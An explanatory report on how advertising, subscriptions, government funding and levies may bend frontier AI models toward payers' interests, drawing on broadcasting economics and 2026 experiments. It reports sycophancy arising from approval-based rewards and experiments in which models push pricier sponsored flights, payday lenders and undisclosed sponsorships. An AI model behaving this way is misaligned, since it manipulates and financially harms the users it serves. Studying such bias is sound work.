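# How the Funding of Frontier AI Training Affects Whose Values Models Serve

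## Who pays for frontier training and how a payer can influence a model

Frontier training is the training of the most capable AI models of the day, from the first data to the final tuning. Only a few companies do it, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). A leading developer now spends tens of billions of dollars a year on training and running models, much of it on computing. Those who pay for this usually want something in return, such as profit, customers, a working tool or an advantage for their nation. More than a billion people ask these models about their health, their work and what to buy. If a payer's wishes can change how a model answers, then the way a society funds training affects whose values the answers serve.

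### How a model gets its behaviour

A model is a program with a vast number of adjustable settings. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. Each error shifts the settings slightly towards a better prediction. The model learns languages, facts, a good deal of reasoning, and the attitudes of the people who wrote the text. It has no settled manner yet and will readily continue any kind of text, including a recipe or a hate pamphlet.

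Tuning supplies the manner. The developer first trains the model on worked examples of good answers. Then the model writes answers of its own and something scores them: a paid rater, a user pressing a thumbs-up button, an automatic check that a piece of code runs, or another model. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is the reward signal, and a common form of the goal is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

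Here x is a request, y is an answer, and r is the score. The model in training is π, and π₀ is the same model before this stage. The KL term measures how far π has drifted from π₀, and β sets how strongly training resists that drift. The second term only limits how far the model changes, while r determines the direction of the change. If a developer adds to r a small bonus for naming a sponsor's product, the model will come to name the product more often, even without a written instruction to do so. If r is the user's approval, the model learns whatever wins approval, which can include sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users even when this is inaccurate or against their interests.

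Several developers also write a model specification, which states how the model should behave. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Staff use such a document to write training examples and brief raters, and a scoring model can apply it directly, so the document influences the model through the examples and the scores. Only testing can show how closely the finished model follows it.

The last layer is the operator's instructions, which apply when the model is in use. An operator is the business that offers a model to users, and is sometimes the developer itself. It can place instructions ahead of whatever the user types, and the user normally cannot see them. A bank, for example, can tell the model to answer only questions about the bank, keep a cheerful tone, and not discuss competitors. Redoing pretraining takes months and a lot of money, while rewriting an operator's instructions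 takes a minute, so a payer who wants a small commercial favour will presumably try to change the instructions first.

### Where the money comes from

A developer pays for computing well before the model earns anything. Investors, lenders and computing partners cover that cost and expect to be repaid from revenue, so revenue forecasts can influence a model before any customer pays for it.

Anthropic's accounts are public because the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, and the operating loss was $567 million. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Anthropic's spending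 commitments matter more for training. They total $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that about $70 billion of this is due within twelve months.

Promises on that scale only make sense if revenue keeps growing fast. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, thought the company's filing left open whether it can sustain the growth it needs to pay for the computing, and noted that more than 80 percent of current revenue came from models no more than six months old. A model evidently brings in most of its revenue for only a short time, and the developer has to plan the next one with buyers in mind.

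OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, so its figures come from investor calls and documents that reporters have seen. In the same quarter it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so customers covered a little under half of its costs. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the year before. To cover the difference, OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had completed an initial $11 billion of the round by November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are not exactly comparable, since Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share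 of some partner sales.

Both investors and customers pay for frontier training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. On those figures, the company had spent only about $10 billion of investors' money, and its customers had covered most of its costs. A month later it raised another $81.3 billion in the largest public offering on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's investors are therefore mainly funding future spending, while OpenAI's cover a shortfall every quarter. In both cases, investors' returns depend on what future customers will pay for.

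Some investors are also suppliers. The State of AI, an industry website, names Amazon and Google as Anthropic's two largest backers and puts Google's stake at about 14 percent. Both companies rent computing power to AI developers, and Google also trains models that compete with Claude. An investor that is also a supplier could withhold money, computing power, or both.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue, which are consumer subscriptions, sales to businesses, metered charges for software developers, and advertising. Business customers now supply most of the total, according to OpenAI's president, cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). Advertising began in February 2026 and had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, roughly 2 percent of total revenue, which was running at about $50 billion a year.

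Advertising may have influence despite its small share, because OpenAI projects that it will bring in $100 billion a year by 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*), and an investor who believes the projection is already counting on that money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called advertising in a chatbot "unsettling" and a last resort, as Landymore recalled, so losses and forecasts together can apparently move a company far from what it first preferred.

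### Four kinds of funding

An investor's return has to come from somewhere, and for a frontier model there are four candidates.

With advertising, sellers pay the developer to reach its users, who pay little or nothing themselves. A seller may buy a labelled space beside the answer, as in ChatGPT, where OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that advertising does not change the answers. Or the seller may pay the assistant's operator for a sponsored recommendation, in which the assistant advises the user to choose the seller's product.

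With subscription, the money comes from the people or organisations that want access to the model. Subscription here includes company contracts and metered charges as well as the monthly household fee the word usually suggests, because in all of them the payer is buying use of the model. In a company contract, the employer pays but the staff use the model.

Government funding comes from general taxation. It can be a grant, free time on a public supercomputer or a contract for services, and ministers or legislators can usually reconsider the amount at the next budget.

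A levy is a compulsory charge on households or firms that funds one purpose and is kept separate from general taxation. The British television licence fee is a well-known example. The government sets the rate of a levy, but it cannot spend the proceeds on other things, such as hospitals or roads, without first changing the rules. No country yet funds frontier training this way.

In practice, developers combine these funding sources. Stan reported that Google had kept advertising out of its chatbot as of June 2026, but Google, which pays for the chatbot, earns most of its income from advertising elsewhere.

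### Five channels of influence

A channel of influence is a way for a payer's interest to change a model's behaviour. Five channels cover most of what people worry about. The examples are invented.

1. The choice of users and products: a developer that sells mostly to software companies spends its tuning budget on programming, and Welsh speakers wait.
2. The reward signal: a developer that earns more the longer people stay gives extra score to answers that keep a conversation going, and the model learns to end every reply with a question.
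3. The written specification: a ministry that finances a model insists on a sentence telling it to treat a disputed border as settled.
4. Operators' instructions: a travel agency tells its assistant to name partner hotels first.
5. The threat to withdraw money: a large investor hints that the next payment depends on dropping a cautious rule that annoys customers.

The choice of users and products is the most ordinary of these and perhaps the strongest, and it can shape a model without anyone intending bias. OpenAI spent much of 2026 pushing its coding agent and other business tools, because that market had the revenue and was where it trailed Anthropic. A model that improves fastest at what companies buy reflects its payers' priorities, even if all its answers are honest.

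Threats work differently because a payer who makes one still needs another channel to get the result. They also leave little evidence. Some investors did trim their pledges to OpenAI's latest round, and the company lowered its target from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI总裁确认2027年上市* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Falling valuations across the AI industry were part of the reason, and there is no sign that any investor wanted ChatGPT to behave differently. Still, a developer that has lost a third of a planned round has a reason to please its remaining investors, whether or not they ask for anything.

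The channels also differ in how much outsiders can see. Anyone can read a published specification, but few people outside the developer see the reward signal, and an operator's instructions are normally hidden from the users they concern. A developer could therefore sincerely publish an admirable specification while the reward signal trains the model to behave differently.

### What "whose values" can mean

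Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to borrow $2,000 for a holiday. The payer here is a lender that advertises through the assistant, and it gains if the answer is yes. The user may want encouragement tonight but be grateful for a warning by next month, so "the user's values" could mean either what the user wants now or what they will later be glad of. The assistant's owner wants the user to come back. The state wants everyone to obey its lending laws, and some states would also want to influence what their citizens read. The wider public has an interest in household debt and honest advertising, but nobody in the conversation represents it.

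The source of funding determines which of these are the same party. Under a household subscription, the payer is also the user. This is the main attraction of subscriptions, but it does not help people who cannot afford the fee. Government funding makes the state the payer, and the state's interests differ most from the public's when the government of the day faces criticism or an election.

"Owner" also needs care, because the people who provide the capital may have little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. The law requires such a company to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it materially affects and against a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI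 for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects most of the directors. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Most holders of the non-voting shares are strategic business partners.

On paper, the investors supply money and get few votes. Mowshowitz read the same document and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would leave insiders mostly in control of the company's direction. Neither reading gives outside investors the final say. But a partner with no vote can still influence the company by charging more for computing, and a shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell.

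### Why people compare AI with broadcasting

Radio posed a similar problem in the 1920s. Anyone with a receiver could listen to a broadcast, and stations had no way to charge them for it, so the money had to come from someone else or be collected from listeners some other way.

Britain funded radio by charging listeners. Households with a receiver had to pay the Post Office ten shillings a year for a licence, and part of the fee went to the British Broadcasting Company (BBC), which radio manufacturers set up in 1922. At first the company also took a cut of the price of every set sold. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that this cut forced the young BBC to invent uses for radio that people wanted. The cut soon ended, but the licence fee remained. In 1927 the company became a public corporation.

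The United States instead came to fund radio through advertising, largely by default. In August 1922 the telephone company AT&T sold airtime on its New York station to a property firm. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, had spoken against radio advertising that same year, but there was no licence fee to take its place, and within about a decade the national networks relied on sponsors' money.

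Many other countries later set up public broadcasters. A public broadcaster has a legal duty to serve the whole public, gets some or all of its income from public money, and is meant to be independent of government. These institutions have operated for nearly a century under different laws and kinds of funding, leaving a record of how payers affect what they pay for. AI has no such record yet, which is the best reason for the comparison.

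Other people compare AI to public broadcasting because of what they would like AI to become. The World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025) explains the wish for a "BBC or PBS for AI" (PBS is the American public television network) by noting that private outlets may take whatever position they like, while public broadcasters have a mission to support shared understanding and a healthy civil society. Chatham House's case for a "British AI Corporation" starts from public distrust. In the polling it cites, 18 percent of the British public trusted technology companies to build AI responsibly, and only 14 percent trusted the government to regulate it responsibly. People who distrust both have an obvious reason to favor an institution that answers to neither shareholders nor ministers, though the evidence is mixed on whether public broadcasters are in fact independent of ministers.

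The comparison has limits, and the World Economic Forum concedes that public AI has no really good historical parallel. The first difficulty is cost. A rich country can run a national broadcaster on a modest charge per household. Chatham House suggested about £250 million to start its proposed corporation, which would cover Anthropic's operating expenses for about two days. The European Union's reported $56 million for an open model is smaller still. It is less than one six-hundredth of what one study estimated for the first three years of a European AI research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. Lessons about protecting a public institution's independence may still apply to AI, but an institution that cannot afford frontier training will have to buy or adapt somebody else's model, along with the values already in it.

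AI models also cross borders, which was not an issue for the early licence fee. British listeners paid for British programmes and could complain to their own members of parliament. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users across the world. If one country's taxpayers or levy payers funded a model with that reach, most of its users would not have helped pay for it and would have no vote over its rules. The same is true today of a model that American investors and business customers pay for.

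Bias is also harder to detect in an assistant than in a broadcaster. A broadcaster sends everyone the same programme, so rival newspapers, politicians and listeners can all check it, and researchers can count the minutes each party gets. An assistant answers each person separately and in private, and its answers vary with the wording of the question, the operator's instructions and chance. If a model favoured a payer in one answer out of twenty, no single user could tell. An outsider would have to ask it the same questions hundreds of times, with and without the payer's interest at stake, and compare the answers.

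## What economic theory predicts about each source of money

Outsiders can rarely observe how funders affect the answers a model gives in private conversations, so it helps to predict what each source of money gives developers an incentive to do. Economists have made such predictions for radio, newspapers and television since the 1950s. They assume that a firm seeks profit, or that a government seeks re-election, and work out what it will supply. Applying their results to AI requires care, because the differences between an assistant and a television channel sometimes reverse the conclusion.

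### Which groups get served

In 1952 the American economist Peter Steiner studied why competing radio stations offered such similar programmes. Suppose 80 listeners want dance music, 20 want drama, and advertisers pay the same for every listener. Three competing stations will all play dance music, because a third of the 80 dance fans is still more than 20 listeners. No station will broadcast drama until there are roughly five. A single owner of all three stations would put drama on one of them, since a second dance station would only take listeners from the first. Steiner concluded that a monopoly could offer more variety than competition.

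In 1977, Michael Spence and Bruce Owen added payment by viewers to the analysis. A channel funded by advertising counts its viewers and has no reason to consider how much each of them values a programme. A pay channel does have a reason, but it usually has to charge everyone the same price. If a programme costs 50 to make, and five viewers would pay 8 each and another five would pay 4 each, it is worth 60 to them altogether. The channel can collect at most 40 at any single price, so it does not make the programme. Spence and Owen found that small groups with strong tastes are underserved under both kinds of funding, and more so under advertising.

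An AI developer makes a similar decision when it considers tuning a model for a particular group, such as the speakers of one language or the members of one profession. It will go ahead if

n × m ≥ F

where n is the number of people in the group, m is the money it can earn from each of them, and F is the cost of tuning. Let F be 50, and let advertising earn 1 per user. The three groups below are invented.

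| Group | People | Each would pay | Subscription revenue | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 2 | 180 | 90 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 60 |

A developer that relies on advertising serves A and C but drops B, whose members value the model far more than anyone else does. A developer that relies on subscriptions serves A and B and drops C, if it can charge each group a different price. If it had to set one price, it would charge 30, serve only B and make a profit of 250. Lowering the price to 2 would bring in A as well but reduce the profit to 100.

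Serving all three groups costs 150, so a levy of about 0.94 on each of the 160 people would cover it. But voters decide how the money is spent, and group A has 90 of the 160 votes. Its members would be better off voting for a levy that paid only for A's version, which would cost about 0.31 a head.

The levy also charges C's members 0.94 for something they would buy only at 0.5, and it spends 50 on a service that is worth 30 to them by that measure. This can still be right if C's members are poor, because what they would pay then understates what they need, or if other people benefit when C is well informed. Weeds, in *Is the Television Licence Fee Fit for Purpose in the Digital Era?*, makes the second argument for public broadcasters. Better-informed voters are good for everyone, including people who never watch the news, so a market will produce too little news. But the benefit arises only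 if people watch, and viewers with a hundred channels often choose something else.

Weeds also notes that a broadcaster funded by compulsory charges has to offer "something for everyone" to keep the public willing to pay. This protects C to some extent, but it also tempts the broadcaster to chase ratings by duplicating what A can already get elsewhere. A broadcaster funded by general taxation has less need to be popular but depends more directly on ministers.

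Now suppose advertisers pay more for richer users: 6 for a member of B, 1 for a member of A and 0.5 for a member of C. Advertising revenue becomes 90 from A, 60 from B and 30 from C. The developer then serves A and B, as it would under subscription, and C loses its free service. Advertising helped C only while advertisers paid as much for its members as for A's. Unequal rates seem more realistic, because an assistant's operator can learn a lot about what a person earns and intends to buy from their conversations.

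An extra viewer costs a television station nothing, but an AI developer pays for computing every time a model answers. If serving each user costs 0.2, C's advertising revenue at the original flat rate falls to 48 after that cost, and the developer drops the group. At a serving cost of 0.5, it drops A too. Subscriptions still cover A and B in both cases. The case that advertising provides universal access is therefore weaker for AI than it was for television, at least until computing gets much cheaper.

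### When there is too much advertising

Advertising also annoys users. Anderson and Coate (2005), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, asked whether commercial broadcasters show more adverts than is best for viewers and advertisers together. An advert is worth showing if the advertiser gains more from it than viewers lose in annoyance, but the broadcaster instead weighs what the advertiser will pay against how many viewers will leave. If viewers have no better alternative, few leave and the broadcaster shows too many adverts. If a rival has a very similar programme, viewers leave easily, and the broadcaster can show fewer adverts than would be best for both groups together.

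The market can also supply too few or too many programmes. Like the model for group B, a programme that viewers love may never appear if it earns little from advertisers. Another may appear mainly because it draws viewers away from a rival. In *Market Provision of Public Goods*, an earlier version of their paper, Anderson and Coate pointed out that because the market can err in either direction, it comes close to the best result under some conditions.

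Anderson and Coate found that charging viewers can reduce the total benefit of broadcasting. A price turns away people who would have cost nothing to serve, and a broadcaster with subscription income may refuse adverts whose value to sellers exceeds the nuisance to viewers. The first reason is weaker for AI, because each user costs something to serve.

A larger difficulty is that annoyance is a poor measure of the harm an assistant does. A banner beside an answer annoys users, but a sponsored recommendation that they mistake for neutral advice does not, even though it may lead them to buy the worse product.

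### How advertisers can influence content

Newspapers provide a closer parallel, because an advertiser may care what the articles say. *What do the Papers Sell?* (Ellman and Germano, 2009) assumes that all readers want accurate news and that advertisers want readers who are receptive to adverts. Accurate reporting on some topics makes readers less receptive. An article about smoking and lung disease weakens every tobacco advert, so rival tobacco companies all want less of this coverage and their pressures do not cancel out.

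In the numerical example that they use, a newspaper's profit is

readers × [price + ½ × α × (1 − t × accuracy)]

Here α is the amount of advertising on offer, accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and t is how much full accuracy reduces an advert's value. The ½ is the newspaper's share of the gain from advertising. More accuracy lets the newspaper charge readers more but reduces what it earns from advertisers for each reader.

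Ellman and Germano set t at ½ and assumed two groups of readers, one that cares a lot about accuracy and one that cares little. A newspaper with no rival and little advertising reports fully and sells only to the first group. When α reaches about 0.97, it cuts accuracy to 3/7 and lowers its price so that everyone buys. When α reaches 4, it gives the paper away with accuracy at 3/8, the lowest level the first group will accept.

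The result changes when there is a second newspaper. With little advertising, the two papers divide the market, with one charging a high price for accurate reporting and the other a low price for less accurate reporting. Once α reaches 0.97, each reader brings in so much advertising money that both papers report with full accuracy and charge nothing to avoid losing readers to a more accurate rival. More advertising therefore leads to better reporting, which Ellman and Germano call a paradox.

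However, advertisers can undo the effect with threats. If they can commit to leaving any newspaper that reports too fully on their topic, accuracy at both papers falls to 3/8 once α reaches about 1.54. Pushing the lone newspaper that low took far more advertising. Ellman and Germano cite a letter in which the carmaker Chrysler told a hundred newspapers and magazines to warn it in advance of content that readers might find provocative. Advertisers seldom have to carry out such a threat, because editors avoid the subject first. A lack of open quarrels with advertisers is therefore weak evidence that editors are independent. The same applies to anyone who supplies a large part of the money, including a bank that offers cheap credit or a government that buys subscriptions in bulk.

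The encouraging result about competition depends on two assumptions that look doubtful for AI. The first is that readers can tell how accurate a newspaper is. If they cannot, Ellman and Germano's analysis implies that any amount of advertising leads to the maximum bias, because accuracy then earns the newspaper nothing. People who ask an assistant about a medicine or a pension often have similar trouble judging the accuracy of the answer.

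The other assumption is that a newspaper cannot pay people to read it. If it can, for instance by including a valuable coupon, competing papers spend their advertising income on attracting readers this way and let accuracy fall to zero. AI developers have many equivalents, such as free image generation or higher daily usage limits, and users may well choose an assistant that offers more of these over one that is more careful about accuracy.

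### What it costs a government to buy silence

Governments have their own reasons to influence what people read. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, model when a democratic government can do this without censorship. In their model, news outlets discover that the government is bad, and the government can offer each outlet cash or a favour to keep quiet, such as a regulation that helps the owner's other businesses. If every outlet accepts, voters learn nothing and the government stays in power, but if even one publishes, all the voters find out.

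Let a be the revenue from the whole audience for the story. If m outlets report it, each earns a/m. One might expect the government to get away with paying each outlet its ordinary share, but that is too little. When all the others are silent, an outlet that speaks gets the whole audience and earns a. The government must therefore pay every outlet as if it were the only one with the news. Favours are also clumsy, so let τ be what the government spends for each unit of benefit that reaches an outlet. With n outlets, silence costs n × τ × a, and the condition for capture in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* is

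n × τ × a < R

where R is what staying in power is worth to the government.

If R is 100, a is 10 and τ is 2, each outlet costs 20 to silence. With four outlets, the government will silence them all for 80. With five, the cost rises to 100 and is no longer worthwhile. If τ falls to ½ because the state has an easy way of rewarding the outlets, each costs only 5, and it would take 20 outlets to make silencing them all too expensive.

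Ownership largely determines τ, the difficulty of influencing an outlet. Besley and Prat expected state-owned media to be the easiest to influence, except where rules give them real independence, as with the BBC. They expected private outlets with many shareholders to be the hardest. An owner with other businesses is easier to influence because a government can favor those businesses. Until 2003, for example, the FIAT group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and a government could please it by limiting imports of Asian cars.

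Some rough data fit the theory. Across 88 countries, heads of government had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state held a large share of the newspaper market, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. Besley and Prat warn against concluding that state ownership causes longer tenure, since a ruler who has been in power for decades has also had more time to acquire newspapers.

The theory predicts that a single national AI model that depends on ministers for money would be vulnerable to government capture, because it has few competitors (low n) and the government can easily transfer benefits to its developer (low τ). Commercial revenue gives some protection, because a company with a large paying audience loses more by staying silent. Advertising revenue can therefore make a developer more expensive for a government to capture, though it also exposes the developer to pressure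 from advertisers.

High entry costs reduce that protection. When Besley and Prat extended the model to let outlets decide whether to enter the market, capture became more likely as entry became more expensive. Entering frontier training costs about as much as entering any information business ever has. In another extension, outlets chose how much to invest in investigation, and the government bought only the best ones. The smaller outlets stayed free but discovered less. Similarly, the most capable models could come within a government's reach while small, independently trained ones stayed outside it.

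In this theory, partial capture is useless because everyone hears about a story once one newspaper breaks it. An assistant's honest answer reaches only the person who asked, so a government could gain by influencing a single popular assistant even if every rival answered freely. The reward for speaking out may also be smaller for AI developers, because honesty gains them users only if people notice it and switch. If people do not, a is small and a government would have to pay little for a developer's silence.

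### Two economic models of AI platforms

In the three-group example, a developer could try to combine its sources of money. It would charge A and B, show adverts to C, and make a profit on all three. The problem is that members of A might take C's free plan. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, analyse this problem for a company that has no rivals and offers a menu of plans, each with its own quality, amount of advertising and price. Users differ in how much they value quality. The company cannot tell them apart, so every improvement to a cheap plan tempts some premium customers to switch down. A user's benefit from a plan is

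θ × q × (1 − δ × ads) − price

where θ is how much the user values quality, q is the quality that the company supplies, and ads runs from 0 to 1. The number δ is the share of the usefulness that disappears at full advertising. It covers answers that steer people towards a sponsor, but also distrust, and details that users hold back because they worry about privacy. Higher quality costs the company more computing. It also makes adverts more valuable, on the assumption that a more capable assistant matches them better to what the user wants.

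Under subscription alone, the company gives the bottom half of users nothing. A useful cheap plan would cost it more in premium sales than the plan would earn. Advertising changes that calculation. With one set of values that Ji and colleagues plot (δ = 0.6), their formulas give the following result, with users ranked by how much they value quality:

- The lowest 25 percent still get nothing useful.
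- Users from there up to about 67 percent get a useful service with full advertising, and they gain.
- Users from 67 to 85 percent see fewer adverts but get a worse service than under subscription alone, and they lose.
- The top 15 percent see no adverts and get the same quality as before, but pay more for it.

In this model, premium users pay more even though they see no adverts, because advertising makes the cheaper plans worse. Premium users then have less reason to switch down, so the company can raise their price. The combined benefit to the company and its users goes up, but users as a group may end up worse off.

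A limit on advertising can therefore help users or harm them. In an example where adverts do great damage (δ = 0.9), total user benefit is about 0.049 when the limit is 78 percent of the maximum, compared with 0.042 under a complete ban and 0.032 with no limit. But where some users still get nothing useful, introducing a slight limit makes users worse off overall, because it reduces the money that pays for the cheapest plans. Ji and colleagues did not estimate their parameter values from a real platform, so their results show what could happen but can't be used to set an actual limit.

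When computing gets cheaper, the company in this economic model improves quality and shows fewer adverts, and everyone is at least as well off. Yet its advertising revenue can rise, because each remaining advert appears in a more useful conversation. In one example, halving the cost of computing raised advertising revenue by about 3.6 percent. A developer that shows fewer adverts each year may therefore still be growing more dependent on advertisers.

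Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, study the same choice over time. For every question from a user who does not subscribe, the company decides whether to include an advert. The user then reads the answer or goes elsewhere. Answers without adverts make people more likely to stay and eventually subscribe, while repeated adverts drive people away, though they may also push some to subscribe to escape them. The company should show an advert when

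P × V ≥ β × (W₀ − W₁)

P is the chance that the user reads an answer with an advert, and V is what the advert then earns. W₀ is the user's expected future value to the company after an answer without an advert, and W₁ is that value after an answer with one. β, between 0 and 1, is the weight the company gives to the future.

Adverts therefore go to the users who mind them least and appear on the questions for which advertisers pay most. A question about insurance is more likely to carry an advert than one about a poem. The company has more reason to leave adverts out when its rivals are better, because annoyed users can leave more easily, and when it is more patient (a higher β). The role of patience is a reason to worry about developers that are short of cash, because a company that must cover this year's computing bill has to give less weight to what its users will be worth in five years.

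Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 users over 20 rounds. Constant advertising earned more at first but then lost users and gained few subscribers, and switching later to answers without adverts did not make up for the loss. The best policy adjusted to each user and question, and this held under eight sets of market conditions. The finding follows largely from the simulation's assumption that advertising drives people away.

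That assumption also makes the result less reassuring. The company holds back because users see adverts and dislike them. If it could earn the same money from sponsored recommendations that users did not recognise, it would no longer have that reason for restraint. Ji and colleagues cite research in which people missed sponsored recommendations in chatbot answers despite a disclosure, so this could happen in practice. A company that follows these incentives would move from visible adverts to hidden influence unless something outside the theory stopped it.

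### What the theory leaves out

A developer's staff might stop it. In these economic models, a company is a single decision-maker that maximises profit. A real developer depends on its employees, and some of them will refuse an improper request, resign over it or tell a reporter. Television news provides some evidence that this can matter. Weeds notes that two British channels, ITV and Channel 4, are funded by advertising and still have highly regarded news. But British rules require accuracy and impartiality in all television news, so the channels' good record may owe as much to the regulator as to the journalists. Professional ethics also do not guarantee that a model serves its users' values, because staff have political and moral opinions of their own.

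Reputation also restrains developers. Suppose hidden sponsorship would earn a developer $1 billion a year, and discovery would cost it $20 billion in lost customers. The scheme is profitable on average if the chance of discovery in a given year is below 5 percent. A trusted developer has more to lose, so it needs less supervision to behave well. But if nobody tests the answers, the chance of discovery is close to zero, and even a very valuable reputation is no deterrent. Outside testing can therefore deter hidden sponsorship even when it finds nothing wrong.

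Competition has different effects in different models. It leads stations to copy each other in Steiner's model, makes newspapers more accurate in Ellman and Germano's, and makes outlets too expensive to silence in Besley and Prat's. The 2026 models include little competition between developers. Ji and colleagues assume a monopoly, and Zhang and colleagues treat rivals as a fixed alternative that never responds. Nobody has yet worked out what happens when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each choose prices, adverts and honesty in response to one another.

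The most serious omission is probably that users often cannot judge the answers they get. The case for subscription assumes that people pay for what is good for them. Someone who pays $20 a month for an assistant can tell whether it is fast, pleasant and fluent, but often cannot tell whether its legal advice was sound. If sycophancy keeps that person subscribed, subscription revenue rewards sycophancy, even without pressure from an advertiser or minister. A ministry or levy board that funds a model also has to judge whether it is any good, and if it relies on usage figures and satisfaction ratings, the developer will have the same reason to flatter users.

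## Experiments with sponsored answers and with training on user approval

Economic theory predicts how a developer has reason to want its model to behave, and experiments can help show whether the model will behave that way. Researchers give a model a reason to favour a payer, keep everything else the same, and count how often its answers change. Most of these experiments test operators' instructions, because anyone with access to a model can write them. Testing the reward signal requires a model that researchers can retrain, so those experiments use small models.

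### A sponsor in the operator's instructions

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, act as the assistant on a flight-booking website. The operator's instructions named three sponsoring airlines and asked the model to favour them, but did not insist. A customer in New York asked for a flight to Mumbai that day, and the model had to recommend one of two flights on similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699. Wu and colleagues describe the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, though at the midpoints of those ranges it cost 2.25 times as much. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of customer and level of reasoning (many models can write out their reasoning before they answer).

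Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Two rewordings of the operator's request made no significant difference, so the result does not depend on one phrase.

Customers who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64 percent of the time on average, compared with 49 percent for customers who seemed poor. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. However, the customers differed in more than wealth. The neurosurgeons and executives were flying to a concert or a holiday, while the warehouse workers and single parents had a family emergency or an urgent problem with a landlord. A model might recommend the sponsored option less often to someone in trouble, whatever their income.

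A follow-up test dealt with part of this problem by stating how much money the customer had, from $400 to $200,000. It also stated the website's commission on a sponsored ticket, which was 1, 10 or 20 percent. Wu and colleagues then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

P(sponsored) = σ( α + β × (cₙ − cₛ)/w + γ × r × cₛ )

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and the ordinary flight, w is the customer's wealth, and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The coefficient α measures the model's general tendency to recommend sponsors, β measures how strongly it responds to the customer's extra cost relative to their wealth, and γ measures how strongly it responds to the website's commission. The researchers put β and γ on a comparable scale.

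Most models responded more to the customer's wealth than to the commission. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 3 Pro had a β of 2.57 and a γ of 0.01, while GPT-5.1 had 0.81 and 0.35. The models mostly reacted to the request itself and took little account of what the sponsorship was worth, whereas a profit-seeking firm in economic theory would push harder for a sponsor that paid more. An operator that wanted its model to favour higher-paying sponsors more strongly would have to write that into its instructions. Even when customers could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the more expensive one 21 percent of the time.

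In the next test, the customer had already chosen the cheaper airline and asked the model to book it. The table gives results for five of the newer models. The first column averages over all customer types and reasoning levels. The other columns cover models with reasoning switched on, and each gives the rate for poorer customers first, then richer ones. The last two columns count only answers that mentioned the sponsored flight.

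| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up after the customer had chosen another | Described it more favourably | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56%, 69% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66%, 93% | 3%, 34% | 74%, 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 94%, 93% | 18%, 43% | 84%, 81% |
| Qwen-3 Next 80B | 70% | 55%, 31% | 55%, 77% | 61%, 76% |
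| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100%, 100% | 93%, 97% | 38%, 35% |

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in any of these answers. The models showed bias in what they mentioned, how warmly they described it, and what they left out, so checking the answers for factual errors would not have revealed the bias.

In the last tests, the models acted as general-purpose assistants with instructions to promote certain sponsors when they believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Ten models received mathematics problems they could solve themselves. All ten solved the problems, but Grok 4.1 Fast also recommended a sponsored study service in 47 percent of its answers, Gemini 3 Pro in 39 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25 percent. GPT-5.1 never recommended it.

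The same ten models then advised users in financial trouble, such as one who could not afford a younger brother's insulin. The sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Nine models recommended them in at least 60 percent of answers, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1 percent.

A model that behaved well in one test could behave badly in another. GPT-5.1 never advertised the study services but often recommended the lenders. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the lenders, but it also almost never disclosed that a flight was sponsored. A developer or regulator would therefore have to test each kind of sponsorship separately.

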